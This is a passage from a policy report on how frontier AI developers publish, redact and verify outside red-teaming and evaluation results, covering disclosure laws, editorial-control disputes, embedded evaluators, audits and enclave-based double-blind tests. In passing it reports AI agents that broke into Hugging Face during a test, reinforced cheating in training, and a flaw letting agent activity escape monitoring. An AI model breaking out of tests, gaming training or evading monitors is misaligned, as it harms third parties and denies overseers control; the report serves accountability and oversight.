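| New York RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Partly required | Absent | Absent | Partly required | Absent | Absent |
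| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Partly required | — | — | — | — | Required |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (as introduced) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | — | — | — | Partly required | Partly required | Required |
| White House accord (promise) | — | — | — | — | — | Partly required |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. SB 53 counts as "partly required" for tester identity because a developer has to disclose how far third parties were involved but doesn't have to name them. It counts as "absent" for independent checking because a developer has to describe its approach to third-party assessment but could truthfully say that it rarely uses any. The EU code counts as "partly required" for hours because the model report has to cover the resources testers received but doesn't have to give person-hours.

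None of the provisions described here requires a developer to publish the testers' names, hours or level of access, or the findings still unresolved at release. The AI Office should receive much of this information from companies that have signed the code, but the public will see it only if the developer chooses to publish it. Even the confidential reports do not include person-hours for each risk area.

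## What to publish, what to withhold and who decides

The law lets developers decide most of what to publish, so the case for publishing it has to rest on reasons other than legal duty. Developers accept some of those reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that public reports by independent assessors can give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, according to ITPro. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as a reason for giving outsiders access. Companies and evaluators disagree more about who makes the final decision when a developer wants something removed.

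### The argument for publishing and its objections

Outsiders have a good claim to a detailed account that the developer doesn't fully control if three premises are true: people outside the company bear much of the risk, the developer has an interest in a favourable account, and outsiders need specific disclosures to compare models and correct mistakes.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first premise. OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test, so another company suffered from a test it had no part in. But outsiders also bear the risks of publication. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". If outsiders' safety is the reason to publish, it is also a reason to leave out whatever endangers them. That is enough to justify withholding attack steps and questions about making weapons, but it hardly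 applies to success rates. An attacker who reads that a jailbreak worked on 10% of requests learns only that some jailbreak exists, which OpenAI already concedes is probably true of any model like Astra. The exception is a new flaw whose description would help attackers find it. In that case, it is better to delay publication until there is a fix than to withhold the finding permanently.

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, which left out the unfavourable outside findings, supports the second premise. However, a developer can have honest reasons for removing information. Anthropic mentions details of computing power and training, which competitors could use. According to Reuters, a person who knows of past dealings with the companies said that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. That overlap is a real problem for descriptions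 of training methods or monitoring systems, but it doesn't justify hiding that a safeguard failed, because a failure rate contains nothing a competitor could copy.

Legal exposure is another reason for caution, but it is a poor reason to withhold test results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that courts may be able to demand board minutes and incident reports once a developer has shared them. A developer can reasonably keep its lawyers' advice private, but if a test result could support a lawsuit, the people who might sue have more reason to see it.

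The objection to the third premise is that specific disclosures can ruin a test. Once test questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without the ability the test measures. Evaluators sometimes add "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that help them detect whether a model has trained on the questions. ISED doubts that anyone can reliably keep public material out of training data, and notes that developers could also train on similar questions they generate themselves. It recommends holding back some of every test, but argues that only a large share would substantially reduce the risk. If a later model scored 90% on the published questions and 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, contamination of its training data would be the likely explanation. The number of questions, their subject and the scoring method can still be public.

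A last objection, which accepts all three premises, is that developers may invite fewer testers if publication is too painful. Reuters reports that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents influenced how METR and Redwood Research drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in. But the same reasoning could justify withholding almost anything, and developers are less free to turn testers away than they used to be. OpenAI, for example, linked its November agreements to its promises under the White House accord. The objection is a fair reason for lighter terms in a short first engagement, as long as those terms have an end date.

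For each part of the record, the objections reach about this far:

| Part of the record | Strongest reason to withhold | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and their ties | Safety of individuals | Some personal names |
| Dates, hours and access | Trade secrets | Details of internal systems, but not the kind of access |
| Instructions to testers | Help to attackers | Exact wording in dangerous subjects |
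| Attack steps and transcripts | Help to attackers | Nearly everything |
| Test questions and answers | Contamination | Most of them, apart from samples |
| Severity, attempts and successes | Help to attackers | Nothing, after a short delay for a fix |
| Fixes and retests | Help to attackers | How the fix works, but not whether it passed a retest |
| Reasons for the release | Legal exposure | Legal advice and trade secrets, but not the findings left open |

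### Four levels of disclosure

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares four amounts of public disclosure. In all of them, the developer receives the full findings privately.

- **Nothing.** This protects every secret and may make developers more willing to host a review. It also means that nobody outside can press the developer to fix what the evaluators found.
- **A statement that the review occurred.** For Model M, it might read: "An independent evaluator tested the safeguards for five days." Readers could easily take this as reassurance, although the safeguards let through 20 of the evaluator's 200 dangerous requests.
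- **A summary.** This covers the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. The two sides may disagree about what belongs in it. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.
- **A detailed report.** This adds the methods, the evidence and the unresolved questions, and can include the terms of the engagement. Readers can distinguish well-supported conclusions from tentative ones. It takes longer to prepare, and there is more for the developer to redact.

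The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates. The clause could encourage a nervous company to take part, but it could also give the public a badly distorted picture.

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 50. The developers publish all 50 clean reports but use the exit clause to withhold 40 of the other 50. Only 10 of the 60 published reports describe a serious problem, so readers might put the rate at 17% instead of 50%. If the developers also disclose that the other 40 reviews took place, a careful reader can work out that the true rate is between 10% and 50%. Disclosing only that a review took place is therefore most useful when readers can count the missing reports.

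The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would have editorial control, and the developer would have a narrow right to redact. The developer would also publish its own response, explaining which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report on its progress.

Even when an evaluator controls the wording of its report, the report can have large gaps if the developer decides which non-public information may appear. METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face break-in was detailed, but the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in it, and the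 report leaves out some context without marking each omission.

### The Canadian proposal

ISED makes maximum transparency the default and asks evaluators to justify what they leave out. It names three kinds of material they may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions at risk of contamination. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, an evaluator can describe how experts built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

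How much detail to share also depends on the audience. The public would learn that a jailbreak got past Model M's filters and how often it worked. A trusted body, such as a government institute, could receive the method under suitable controls. The developer would get everything it needs to repair the flaw. This is better than either publishing or withholding everything, because outside experts can still examine what the public can't see.

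ISED's list of reasons to withhold doesn't include trade secrets or legal exposure. ISED may not have deliberately rejected them, since it is addressing evaluators, who have few trade secrets of their own in a developer's model. The proposal also doesn't settle who decides when an evaluator thinks a detail is safe to publish and the developer disagrees.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

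In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies which publication arrangements applied to their outside evaluators. OpenAI, answering about o3, chose four options, including one under which evaluators could publish without its approval. It explained that this option applied only to tests done after the model's release. Results from testing before release were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards.

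When the Future of Life Institute asked again in 2026, OpenAI gave the same four answers for GPT-5.5 and added a fifth, "Findings remain internal". OpenAI explained that some evaluators prefer not to make their full findings public, citing some testing by CAISI and AISI as an example. The new answer may therefore reflect better reporting of an old practice rather than less openness. OpenAI also cited METR, which had published an independent account and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed its "conclusions, takeaways or tone".

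The only arrangement Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro was that it published its own high-level summary of the evaluators' findings and had the final say over the text. Another company, apparently Anthropic, reported that evaluators could publish their findings after it reviewed and possibly redacted them, and that it also wrote its own summaries.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, gave the most generous answer in 2025. It claimed to have committed in advance to reproducing an independent report without redactions. But it said only that it intended to share its model with evaluators, and it declined to name them. In 2026 Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. xAI had given the same answer in 2025 and did not return the 2026 survey. Publication rights matter little if nobody has tested the model, so a survey should ask for an example of a report published under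 each arrangement.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes his proposal as allowing the developer to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and that companies could protect sensitive information.

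However, Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, though one of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they give a developer great power over a report if "confidential" means anything not already public.

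Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. This reply confirms part of the story. Amodei's promise, as Reuters quotes it, included no exception for new evaluators.

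OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a company that can remove any confidential information has little need to approve the rest of a report.

Both companies reportedly feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Editorial control does not stop evaluators from passing on what they remember. Two other measures under discussion address the fear more directly: having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

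### Agreements since October

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes the terms. Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

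METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it wider rights. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and can challenge redactions.

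A week later, METR and Redwood described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. This arrangement doesn't match the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters. The pilot may have been an exception, or the practice may have become standard later. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

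*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers OpenAI's agreements of 16 November and quotes the terms published by Apollo Research, which will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

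Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could confirm this from the system's logs. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

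| Engagement | Who controls publication | Can evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Both sides agreed on a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Not independently |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic must approve | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic, highest tier | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Yes, and they can question them |
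| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo, subject to redactions that may cover evidence | Yes, and they can explain the effect |

OpenAI's terms disappointed critics. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but wrote that the arrangements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can withhold information and choose which employees speak to the assessors. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

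Apollo's publication terms are clearly better than the summer pilot's. Their main weakness is that OpenAI can limit the public evidence for Apollo's conclusions, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also notes. If OpenAI did this often, readers would have to take Apollo's published conclusions on trust.

### Two redactions in Model M's record

The independent evaluator's full entry on Model M's jailbreaks includes the results given earlier and the four steps of the attack. The developer considers two ways to shorten it for the public.

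The first version reads, "An attack [four steps removed because they would help attackers] got past M-2's filters on 20 of 200 dangerous requests. On a second try, 17 of the 20 worked again. The evaluator rates the severity as high and the developer rates it as low."

The second reads: "The evaluator tried 200 dangerous requests on M-2 with its filters on. The developer has since strengthened its safeguards."

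Readers of the first version can't carry out the attack, but they know that the safeguards were unreliable and can compare the rate with a later model's. The second version is true, but it would read the same whether none or all of the 200 requests had succeeded, and many readers would assume that the test went well. It also doesn't show that anything has been left out.

### A test for a legitimate redaction

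METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR, which had read the full text, considered the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

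It found all five redactions reasonable, because publication would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding of the risk. But it noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that part of another could have been published with little harm. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance.

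Model M's two versions suggest a slightly stricter test, in the form of three questions for the developer:

1. What specific harm would publication cause? "It would help attackers repeat the jailbreak" is an answer, but "it is confidential" isn't.
2. Is this the smallest removal that would prevent the harm? Removing the four steps is enough to stop readers from copying the attack.
3. Would the developer have removed the same item if the result had been good? Model M's developer would happily have published "0 of 200", so it can't claim that success rates are too sensitive to publish.

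The third question is especially useful for commercial sensitivity, one of the grounds in Amodei's proposal, because it separates secrets competitors could use from facts that are merely embarrassing. A bad result is nearly always commercially sensitive, since it may put customers off.

A redaction can pass all three questions and still remove something important. Suppose Model M's monitoring system reads a random 5% of conversations. An attacker who knew this could calculate that ten conversations have about a 60% chance of all going unread (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The developer has a good reason to hide the figure and would hide it even if it were higher, but readers who don't know the figure may greatly overestimate the protection. The developer can withhold it from the public if the evaluator can tell readers that something material is missing and a trusted body can see the figure.

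### Telling readers that something is missing

The published report should mark each removal and give the reason and the length of the missing text. The evaluator should then state whether the missing material affects a conclusion, and which one. If the developer removed a figure about monitoring, for example, the evaluator could write: "The developer removed one number for security reasons. That number affects our view that the monitoring is weak." This tells readers that the evaluator considers the monitoring weak without giving an attacker the number.

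Redaction marks don't show information that was never in the draft. While reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR learned privately of methodological problems in Anthropic's tests of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR disclosed this in its review, but it did not check whether each thing it learned privately belonged in Anthropic's report. An evaluator's statement should therefore cover important omissions as well as deletions.

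Deciding on the questions in advance makes omissions easier to notice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly report whether they can verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI covers four such claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Because the claims are public, readers will notice if a report has no verdict on one of them. Model M's developer could also publish its list of planned tests before the results come in.

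Some contracts forbid evaluators to mention redactions. An evaluator could still include a standard sentence, such as "No redaction affected our conclusions", in every report where it is true and leave it out otherwise. Regular readers would notice its absence. A developer might argue that the omission breaches the contract, so evaluators would be safer if they negotiated an explicit right to disclose redactions before starting work.

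One way to divide the decisions is for the developer to propose redactions by a fixed deadline, with a reason for each, and for the evaluator to decide what the conclusions are and whether a redaction is material. If they can't agree, someone who has read the full text and works for neither of them, such as an official at a government institute, should decide whether the redaction stands. Until then, the evaluator can publish the report without the disputed passage and with a note that it disagrees with the redaction.

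## How outsiders can check the record

Even when a developer has redacted nothing, readers have to decide whether to believe its record. They need answers to three questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others:

- Is each statement true? The evaluator reported that 20 of its 200 dangerous requests got past M-2's filters, and someone could check that figure against the transcripts.
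- Is the record complete? All 12 findings about Model M could be accurate while a thirteenth is missing.
- Does it apply to the released model? The institute and the evaluator tested M-1 and M-2, and the developer retrained the model before releasing it.

A record's completeness is usually the hardest thing to establish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a developer that privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, and then published the top score. MINT identifies the developer as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Even if the published score was accurate, checking it would not have revealed the other versions.

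### Comparing the tester's account with the developer's

The easiest check is to compare the dates, versions, results and conclusions in the tester's own report with those in the system card. This mainly tests whether statements are true. It can also reveal a finding that is missing from one document, but not one that is missing from both.

Readers can check a tester's own list of its work for engagements that a system card doesn't mention. METR, for example, publishes a dated list of its assessments and marks whether the company took part in each. However, a contract that forbids publication would keep an engagement out of both documents.

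Someone who can read the developer's private documents can check much more. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, but put the gain below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

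The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. Nobody could have known that from the public report alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed".

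Accurate statements can still fail to support a conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and decided that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Reporting the answers accurately would not have fixed these problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

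### Repeating tests after release

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the version customers use, which is the most direct public check on whether the record applies to that version. This check works best for models with downloadable weights, which outsiders can run without anyone's permission. METR's list includes 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Outsiders have only a customer's access to a closed model, so they can't switch off the filters to measure its underlying ability.

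Model M's developer retrained the model after the evaluator reported its jailbreaks, but nobody repeated the test. Suppose a university group makes the same 200 requests after release and 8 succeed, compared with 20 in the evaluator's test. If the success rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur only about 2% or 3% of the time, so the retraining probably helped. If about 20 succeeded again, the group would have no evidence that the retraining helped.

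Neither result would show whether the evaluator's original figure was correct, because the group would have tested a different version. The group would also need the details of the attack, which the public record rightly omits. A government institute that holds the details could share them with researchers it trusts, or run the test itself. The group should also publish the date of its test, since developers can update a model at any time.

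### Auditing logs and contracts

An auditor with access to the developer's log can choose entries at random and compare them with the transcripts. If 5% of the entries were wrong, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But random checks can't reveal deleted entries.

To look for missing entries, the auditor needs to compare the record with sources created for other purposes, such as payments, contracts and server logs. Model M's record lists 820 attempts by the evaluator: 200 dangerous requests, repeats of the 20 that had succeeded, and 600 attempts to get help with a cyberattack. If the server log contained 1,400 attempts from the evaluator's account, 580 would be missing from the record. They might be practice runs, but someone should have to explain them.

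Contracts can show who set the scope, whether payment depended on the results and whether the tester was free to publish. An auditor can also compare the list of contracts with the list of testers to see whether the record leaves out an organisation.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning this sort of work into a profession. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, given deep but secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

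An audit of this kind covers the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and how its staff use unreleased models. The risks it covers are misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Red teaming would therefore be only part of the evidence.

Because auditors can't all be equally confident in their conclusions, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

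- **AAL-1.** Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. In January 2026 this was the most that existing practice achieved, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2.** Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
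- **AAL-3.** Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes. The paper doesn't consider this feasible yet.
- **AAL-4.** Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

An AAL-1 audit of Model M could confirm that the transcripts supported the seven verified fixes. It would probably miss a finding that the developer had deliberately deleted, because the auditor would be working from the developer's documents. An AAL-2 audit would make a deletion harder to hide but couldn't rule one out. An auditor's conclusion should always appear with its AAL, because readers may otherwise assume that an audit meant only to find mistakes also checked for deception.

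Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically once any of those assumptions no longer held. For example, an audit of M-2's filters would lapse when the developer retrained the model.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or want to see them audited, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), so they would benefit from demand for audits. But they also propose that their profession be supervised by a body modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such oversight seems essential now that Illinois will require audits that the developer commissions.

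### A test whose questions Google couldn't see

In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way to test a closed model without either side revealing its secrets. When evaluators use a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read every test prompt. The developer may promise not to keep the prompts, but any that leak into training data can ruin the test. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

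Their solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The keys stay inside the hardware, so even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read the contents. A double-blind test works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
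2. The enclave computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a key that derives from secrets built into the chip. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects. A mismatch means that the software isn't what they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its prompts and code.
4. Either side can hide parts of its code. A separate program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
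5. Both sides approve the code before it runs. The results go only to whoever they agreed should receive them.

AVERI used this set-up to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The prompts came from a reserve set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

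*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's own account of its trial, compares the problem to a student who has seen the exam questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, which had less at stake because it used an old public model and public questions. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes the software used in both trials.

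Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, are frank about how far the pilot fell short of the design:

- Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a great deal of engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, which would be the best way to confirm that it contains nothing unexpected.
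- Google's own services signed and verified the certificate for the enclave.
- The pilot used a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many working together.

Google's role in the verification is the most serious of these limits. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them, and Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model AVERI was testing. Repeating the test on another company's cloud would give stronger evidence. This need not take much extra computing, since the encryption slows the work by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

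The public also learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot. MINT reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a score. The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but the method mainly helps verify whether a result is true. A developer could still run ten blind tests and publish only the best one. The design also suits a fixed list of prompts better than red teaming, in which testers adapt each attack to the model's last answer.

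The same hardware could help users check whether a result applies to the model they are using. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs the audit inside an enclave and lets users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model. If Model M's developer offered this, customers could check for themselves that they were getting the audited version.

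A third use is checking logs. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an open-source language model inside an enclave, where it could repeatedly check a company's internal practices for an outside auditor. The auditor could verify which model ran the checks, but the results would still depend on which logs the company supplied and how well the model interpreted them.

### Two assessments inside the companies

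In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat-processing plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the first two attempts at frontier AI companies, both in 2026.

The first was METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March. Among other vulnerabilities, a METR employee found a flaw that could make Anthropic's monitoring much less likely to examine an AI agent's activity. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The finding is good evidence for working inside a company, since an outsider sending prompts to a finished model would probably never have found the flaw. But one person looked at only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so the result reveals little about the rest.

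During their six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board through which the company's agents had communicated. Being on site made it easier to ask questions. For example, they asked how OpenAI had put together the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first one had gaps.

The evaluators still depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them, since they couldn't query the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They and OpenAI had also agreed to leave out of the scope how the behaviour arose during training and how to address it. MINT notes that OpenAI's own report on the incident covers part of this. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and wrote that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced".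 No outsider has checked this finding, even though it concerns the cause of the incident. A record of an embedded assessment should therefore list what the scope excluded as prominently as what the evaluators found.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR returned to Anthropic for a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives dates of 12 August to 29 October and staffing of about two and a half full-time people. At 35 hours a week each, that is roughly 960 hours, or nine times the effort of the March pilot.

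METR examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing, staffing and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but it was uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers, and that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

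Readers can check very little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions. But METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. These specific harms are a better reason for redaction than confidentiality alone. But readers have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence its own staff disagreed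 about, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

A second evaluator with the same access would be a useful check on METR's estimate. If it reached a similar estimate without seeing METR's, readers would have more reason to believe both, and Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything further. An error in the data Anthropic supplied could still make both estimates wrong.

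### Commitments to embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

McCandlish described METR's 11-week assessment as separate from Anthropic's commitment. Only METR's employee-like access at Anthropic and the narrower work of four organisations at OpenAI follow from the two promises.

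*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends terms that readers can use to judge such arrangements. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. At a minimum, evaluators should examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows the agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. A senior employee should be accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government body if that fails.

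Fairly ordinary measures can address the companies' fear of losing secrets. For example, evaluators can work on company-managed devices and wait a set period before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by such a rule could pose less risk to a developer's secrets than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

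Embedded evaluators are also the best available check on whether a red-teaming record is complete. They can see findings as they are logged during testing, so a developer would have difficulty removing one later unnoticed. But they can stay only as long as the company allows, because neither Amodei's promise nor Altman's is legally binding.

### What staff can add, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may know which tests the company dropped and whether a severity rating changed between the log and the summary for management. Evaluators on site may hear about these changes in informal conversations, as well as concerns that staff have never raised with their managers. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of what happened, so their statements are most useful when they lead an auditor to a document that can confirm them.

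Checking the record from outside can be difficult, as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 shows. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. An outsider would need to see the messages, the rules in force at the time and the evaluators' contracts to judge the case, and would need to know whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches in the same way. Without that evidence, outsiders can't conclude that the dismissals were retaliation or that they were justified.

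Clearer agreements could prevent some of these disputes. A developer and an evaluator can decide in advance which subjects any employee may discuss without permission, and give staff a confidential way to contact the evaluator about anything else. The developer can also promise in writing not to punish employees who use these channels in good faith, so that they have a safe alternative to breaking the rules.

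### A fingerprint of the findings list

Testers and developers can both be tempted to change a finding after release. Outsiders can detect such a change if the tester uses a cryptographic commitment. The tester publishes a short fingerprint of its findings list before release, keeping the findings private, and reveals the list later so that outsiders can check it against the fingerprint.

The method is easiest to follow with a simplified fingerprint. Suppose Model M's evaluator wants to commit to one result, 20 successes in 200 requests:

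1. The evaluator picks a random secret number, 4831.
2. It writes the successes, the requests and the secret number one after another, which gives 202,004,831.
3. It divides this by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, 1,716. This is the fingerprint, and the evaluator publishes it before the release.
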